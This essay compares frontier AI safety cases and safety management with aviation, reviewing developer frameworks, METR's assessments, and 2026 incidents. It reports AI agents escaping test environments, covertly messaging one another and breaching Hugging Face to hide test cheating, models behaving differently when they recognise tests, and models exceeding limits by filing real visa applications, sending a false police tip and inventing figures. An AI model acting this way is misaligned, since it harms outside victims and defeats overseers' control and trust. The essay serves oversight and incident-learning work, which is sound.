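In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that plans for outsiders to verify safety cases are premature. Ajeya Cotra works with METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. She argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She therefore thinks investigators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible so that outsiders can check the investigators as well as the companies.

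Cotra is right that a diagram cannot make up for a missing measurement, but a structured argument can show which measurement is missing, as the airline's case did with its untested assumption about the deadlines. She still calls auditing safety cases a valuable role for outside groups, and her point is about what the field most lacks now.

### What developers have promised

In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said it would review a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels. It extended the review to large-scale use inside the company for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Such a model could do damage before any customer has access to it.

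Anthropic's policy has moved towards Greenblatt's format. An earlier version required the company, once its models could automate enough AI research, to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. The company practised on its existing models in Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". It now publishes regular risk reports. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says the third version of the policy also dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change may be necessary, but a safety argument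 has much less force if the company has not said what it will do when the argument fails.

OpenAI has gone furthest in moving the safety case to before a model's release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company says that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

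卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises the guidelines. The documentation should cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, contains it during training, and monitors it. A colleague outside the team that wrote the case then writes a dissent report, identifying flaws and independently estimating the risk, and the team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI should also have a plan for pausing every affected run if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

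These guidelines answer much of the York criticism because they require the argument while the developer can still change the training. The dissent report resembles Matthew Squair's proposal that somebody argue that a system is unsafe, but Squair wanted people with no stake in the system, and OpenAI's dissenters are employees. The leaders with vetoes also run a company that needs the model. According to 卜, auditors should have enough access to check whether the case holds, which would help if they could also publish their findings.

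Dissent also depends on people feeling safe to express it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety cases programme. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of a breach of trust over sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this and say that colleagues are now afraid to speak. They urge the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right, but the dismissals may make employees more reluctant to write dissent reports.

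For models it releases, OpenAI already commits to writing down why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. This is the start of a safety case. The conditions resemble the context and assumptions in a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram, and a reviewer can check them when circumstances change.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

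The fullest public argument by a developer is probably Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, contains eight numbered claims. They include three of the four types of argument that Clymer and colleagues described:

| Type of argument | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
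| Trustworthiness | Expected harm from known misalignment is low; severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely; expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low |
| Control | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, and somewhat likely to prevent it from unknown, pervasive misalignment |

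Another claim, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, serves the same purpose as the airline's assumption that its hazard log is complete.

Anthropic combines four lines of evidence to show that unknown, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: experience with its earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to produce bad behaviour, details of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It describes each line of evidence alone as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose somebody starts with a 20% chance of misalignment, or odds of one to four, and each line of evidence divides the odds by three. If the four are independent, the odds fall 81-fold and the chance drops to about 0.3%. If they all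 share one weakness and so count as a single line of evidence, the chance is still about 8%. A shared weakness is plausible, because if good behaviour in tests can mislead Anthropic about its current models, it could have misled the company about earlier ones too.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's checks.

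Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

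So METR accepted the conclusion but only part of the argument. It relied on the argument from inability, which gets weaker with each new model. If the next model is much more capable, Jurkovic and colleagues' agreement about July will be little evidence that the same conclusion holds for it, and the safety case will have to rely more on the methods that failed to reassure them. The review also shows why public readers need somebody who has seen the withheld material, since the public evidence alone would have made the monitoring look better than METR thought it was.

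METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A threshold is meant to prevent arguments at a critical moment, but it can't do that if two informed groups disagree about whether the same models have crossed it.

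### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can notice signs that they are in a test and may act differently when they do, whereas an aircraft engine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. In Assurance 2.0 terms, this is an undercutting defeater. It weakens the link between good behaviour in tests and a claim about behaviour in use, but does not show that a model is dangerous.

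AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in a share *b* of real tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The tests will then show dangerous behaviour at a rate of

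*b*(1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.96, the measured rate is one twenty-fifth of the real rate. Running 3,000 tests with no failures would normally support an upper limit of 0.1%, but only about 120 of these tests are informative, so the limit for real use is 2.5%.

That is close to the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and may not change its behaviour even if it does. It might also suspect a test during real work, which would make its behaviour in tests a better guide to its behaviour in use. To judge how much the defeater matters, a developer has to know how often the model suspects a test, both in testing and in use, and how its behaviour changes when it does.

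Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, as an example of risk reduction. In that work, new training cut the rate of covert misbehaviour in tests from over 10% to under 1%. However, OpenAI and Apollo Research also found that models misbehaved less when they were aware of being evaluated, and could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. A safety case that cited the lower rate without this caveat would overstate what the training had achieved.

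The same doubt affects the incident with the fake accounts. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. But when AISI told Mythos 5 in the replays that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, its rate of attack did not fall. Recognising a test is therefore not the only influence on a model's behaviour, and a developer cannot assume that a model misbehaved in a test only because it thought the scenario was not real.

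Anthropic lists among the limits of its argument that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The doubt belongs there, but listing it does not show how much it should weaken the other claims. A reviewer would want to know which of the eight claims would still hold if the company discounted most of its behavioural tests. The claims about safeguards would weaken least, provided that the company had tested the safeguards against deliberate attempts to defeat them rather than just watching the model behave well.

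Developers can also compare test results with records of real work, and most use other AI models to monitor a model's actions and written reasoning. But in AISI's pre-deployment tests, several of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss in its ability to monitor reasoning. Korbak and colleagues, who had worked on the problem at OpenAI, want developers to stop making changes that make models harder to monitor for as long as safety depends on monitoring. OpenAI's decision meant relying less on a control argument and more on a trustworthiness argument. A model's ability to recognize tests weakens trustworthiness arguments the most, because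 their main evidence is that the model behaved well in tests.

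## Safety management at frontier AI developers

The largest frontier AI developers have built many parts of a safety management system (SMS), usually under other names. In 2026 some of their models got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, and the companies' handling of these incidents shows how well the parts work together.

### The parts that exist

A frontier safety framework, in which a developer ties safeguards to its models' capabilities, is the closest thing to an airline's safety policy. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies pair a measure of risk with a measure of control. For example, a company might decide that a model is dangerous once it can complete half of a set of hard hacking exercises. The company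 would then need safeguards that stop 999 in 1,000 misuse attempts, and would have to pause if it could not provide them. This threshold works like the trigger on an airline's safety performance indicator, except that the company measures what the model can do in a test rather than what goes wrong in use.

| SMS component | What leading developers have | What is partial or missing |
|---|---|---|
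| Policy, objectives and resources | Published frameworks, safety committees, some board oversight | A single accountable executive; a measurable limit on acceptable risk; clear authority to stop a release |
| Risk management | Tests for listed dangers, with safeguards tied to the results | A search for dangers that are not on the list |
| Safety assurance | Monitoring, incident plans, some outside reviews | Internal audit; monitoring of every internal test; published counts of near misses |
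| Promotion | Policies to protect staff who raise concerns | Staff confidence in those policies; a way to pass lessons between teams and companies |

An airline must name one person who is accountable for safety. OpenAI's governance framework instead makes two of its companies responsible, one for complying with Californian law and the other for complying with European rules. The framework lists the head of preparedness among the officers who may propose changes to it, but that role may no longer exist. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, reports that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in August. An airline would have to assess the risks of such a reorganisation before making it.

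Outside auditing is at an early stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. The paper calls for auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. It also calls for findings to expire when the underlying assumptions change, because a software update can make a finding misleading within days.

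For safety promotion, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives staff anonymous channels for raising concerns about workplace conduct and the safety of the company's technology, and it forbids retaliation. Staff may not trust the policy, since the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October say that their former colleagues are afraid to speak.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

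Stelling and colleagues, working at the risk-management group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

| Dimension | Median score | Score from copying the best of all twelve |
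|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Looking for previously unknown risks is one of the main purposes of an SMS, but most companies scored close to zero on commitments to do so. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. For loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, they typically described research plans instead of safeguards. Only Anthropic documented a role similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

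SaferAI scored whether companies had made written commitments, not how good those commitments were. A company may do more or less than it has promised, so a score of 18% does not mean that it does 18% of what safety requires. The differences between the dimensions are more informative. Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but even their combined best practice in risk analysis scores only 28%.

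Ziosi and colleagues offer a way to explain this difference by sorting the open problems in frontier AI risk management into three kinds: those without scientific consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but have not done it. Weak risk analysis seems to come largely from a lack of scientific consensus, since nobody knows how to turn a test score into the probability of a catastrophe. A developer without a risk officer has failed to do what banks and power companies already do. To keep their paper manageable, Ziosi and colleagues left out monitoring, reporting and communication, which make up much of the assurance and promotion in an SMS and failed most visibly in 2026.

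SaferAI also found that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors. A company might release a model if it adds little to the danger from models already on sale. Suppose each release may add 10% to the existing risk. After twenty releases across the industry, the risk would be

1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times

what it was at the start, although every company had kept its promise.

For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached a danger threshold. OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear who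 at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

The index grades frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI, so it supports SaferAI's findings less than it might seem to. Its evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, a few weeks before the best test of these arrangements so far.

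### What the law requires

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks commit to maintaining a standing framework and writing a report on each of those models. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and a transparency report for each model.

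OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both sets of rules. The standing framework resembles an SMS, as it covers responsibilities, an incident response plan, a review at least once a year, and a public log where OpenAI explains important changes within 30 days. The report on each model resembles a safety case, because OpenAI also has to justify accepting the remaining risk.

For models under the EU rules, OpenAI will revise the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined this justification. A serious incident could do so, as could a new connection between the model and OpenAI's other systems. Experience in operation can therefore lead OpenAI to reconsider its argument, as it should, but this commitment covers only very severe risks. OpenAI's definition of these includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage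 in a single incident. An airline's SMS also covers much less severe harm, such as a mechanic's crushed finger.

Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and the state can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, names this approach in its title. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The approach suits a technology that changes faster than legislators can write rules, but it gives companies an incentive to promise less, because California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

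Both sets of rules require companies to report certain incidents. Under the EU code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The deadline starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so it doesn't make companies notice incidents sooner.

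### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than in the versions its customers use. It meant to keep the AI agents away from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. The agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models and datasets.

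| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and others reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes the software store. Staff rebuild it, which also erases the message board, and the evaluations resume |
| 10–13 July | The agents find login details for Hugging Face and break into its servers |
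| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19–21 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the cause, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

The table combines information from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face itself found the intrusion, and reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack.

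OpenAI therefore had about six weeks of warning. Its staff had seen the agents break two important restrictions, but the leaders who handled the crash in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They repaired a broken software store, but the larger problem was that the agents were escaping their controls. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, engineers who understood an earlier near miss failed to pass the lesson on to operators at other plants.

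OpenAI also had a suitable monitoring tool, which used AI to read the models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these evaluations. The company says the tool's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, although OpenAI made the estimate in August, when it knew what to look for. Some agents had written that the activity was clearly unethical and that they would not take part. Those notes could have served as near-miss reports if anyone had been reading them at the time.

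OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or let it restart. When models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, use tools in training or evaluation, their reasoning must now be monitored. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This last change may matter most, because the on-call staff in June let the evaluation continue when they saw no need to stop it, and the new rule would require a good reason to continue. Thirty minutes is still a long time for software, since hundreds of agents were using one of the ways into Hugging Face within hours of its discovery.

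OpenAI asked METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 had joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce answers to the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could hide their cheating. Locking away the answers would therefore not have removed their main motive. OpenAI had limited the investigation to 7–13 July, so METR and Redwood could examine how the agents behaved during the attack but not why the company had failed to act on the warnings in May and June, which is the more important question for an SMS.

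### Incidents that took longer to find

On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the company discovered this by reviewing more than 141,000 past evaluation runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the earliest incidents dated from April and that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment had been set up with a connection.

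Three incidents in 141,000 runs is an average of one in 47,000. At that rate, a review of 10,000 runs would have had about an 80% chance of finding no incidents. The incidents were probably not spread evenly across the runs, because a model could reach other organisations only from a test environment with a working connection. Reviewers who knew which environments had a connection could have checked the runs from those environments first.

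In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of operational security combined with two faults in the model: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It then gave METR broader terms than OpenAI had given it. Anthropic says METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it.

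Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside the limits set for them. A September letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered. The figure is still not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three incidents were the only failures or the worst of hundreds.

In another case, outside researchers traced roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German software wiki to OpenAI's agents, and the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI promised a disclosure policy, and on 16 September it published one and disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, 2026). In one incident, a model searched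 for other people's login keys and invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to a public website so that other agents could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files.

Under the new policy, any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, have no fixed deadline. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if they think the company is wrong to withhold a case. These are recognisable parts of an SMS, but the cases with no deadline are also the most likely to involve a victim outside the company. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it.

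In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed real applications for American visas. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form did not load, it found the real one on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed one application in May and nineteen in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The State Department had processed none of them. The May application was an especially useful near miss because it did no damage and its cause was still present three months later. Anthropic has since revised its evaluation process.

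An Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew, so a rule requiring disclosure within six days would have shortened it by about a week at most. A daily check for messages to outside websites might have shortened it by two months.

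### Incidents that the rules miss

California's SB 53 requires incident reports, but state officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the law's threshold. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, though EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, cites both gaps as evidence that current rules do not reliably lead companies to report, investigate and learn from such incidents.

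Europe's reporting rules may also have gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach, a model OpenAI never intended to release. The posts on the German wiki also don't fit neatly into any of the EU code's categories, because they caused no obvious breach or measurable harm.

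GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of serious cases, preservation of data, follow-up on promised fixes, and wider sharing of lessons. Another proposal is a more reliable way to identify whose agent took an action. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but OpenAI did not link the agents to its own tests until four days after Hugging Face's announcement. With a reliable label on the agents, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI during the attack.

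In October, after Anthropic reported incidents involving government systems, the White House told AI developers that they must disclose such incidents immediately (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). A task force began to design a reporting process. In mid-October, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards institute NIST issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

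In the agencies' central definition, as Hoefer describes it, a *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. It counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the event belongs in a different category. A *control near miss* is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies want developers to keep tamper-evident logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause, and strengthen the controls before restarting.

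These definitions improve on rules that apply only after serious harm. What OpenAI's team saw in late May, weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, would probably have qualified as a control incident, or at least a near miss. But the practices are voluntary, and the government has not yet explained how they fit with the White House's demand for immediate disclosure.

### The case for an aviation-style reporting body

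In American aviation, some of the organisations that learn from incidents do not enforce the rules. Pilots and other staff can report hazards confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. Because NASA does not regulate airlines, people who report to it have less reason to fear punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, also has no regulatory power. Wei and Heim call NASA's system the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They find that systems rarely succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible, because people who fear a fine are less candid. A regulator may also prefer not to collect reports that make its own work look bad.

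An equivalent for AI could combine a confidential reporting channel for employees with a board that investigates serious incidents and sets the scope of its own investigations. Such a board could have asked why nobody at OpenAI acted on the warnings in May, regardless of which dates the company wanted the investigation to cover.

Sharing incident reports also matters because developers make similar mistakes. Anthropic's models reached outside systems in April, and OpenAI's did in July. Meta later said its models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic announced the results of its own review nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. With a reporting body, a company could check for the same problem without waiting for a rival's incident to become public.

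Secrecy is a serious objection, because an incident report may describe a security flaw that others could exploit, or reveal how a company trains its models. Wei and Heim distinguish between security weaknesses, which can be dangerous to share, and safety hazards, which people need to know about. The Hugging Face breach involved both, since the agents used flaws that nobody had known about. The body could send technical details only to those who must repair the flaw, and later publish the general lesson so that others can still learn from the incident.

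Competition may also discourage companies from reporting near misses, although airlines compete and still report to NASA's system. A developer that reports fifty near misses may look more dangerous than one that has not looked for any, particularly to investors. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, the same month it disclosed the visa applications. Voluntary reporting penalises the most candid company, so there is a good argument for requiring every developer to report serious near misses and publishing only totals for less serious ones.

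Liability is the hardest problem for candid incident reporting. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI for more details about the Hugging Face breach, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena two days before the company published its findings. Hoefer observes that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a prosecutor as to another safety team. GovAI proposes testing a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for companies that report early and honestly. It should prevent the report from being used against the company, but the company should still face the consequences of the incident. Hugging Face should still be able to claim for its losses using evidence from its own servers, and gross negligence should cancel the protection, as it can in aviation.

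Finally, there may be too few comparable events to learn from, because AI developers replace their models within months and use them for very different work. This is a good reason not to calculate accident rates from a handful of breaches. It is a weaker objection to collecting near misses, which are much more common, or to studying problems that can recur with the next model, such as test environments with unintended internet access, alerts that staff dismiss, and teams that don't tell each other what they have seen. If Anthropic had caught and reported its April incidents at the time, the report would not have revealed the particular flaws that OpenAI's agents used, but it would have given OpenAI's staff a reason to stop the tests in late May, when they first saw agents on the internet.
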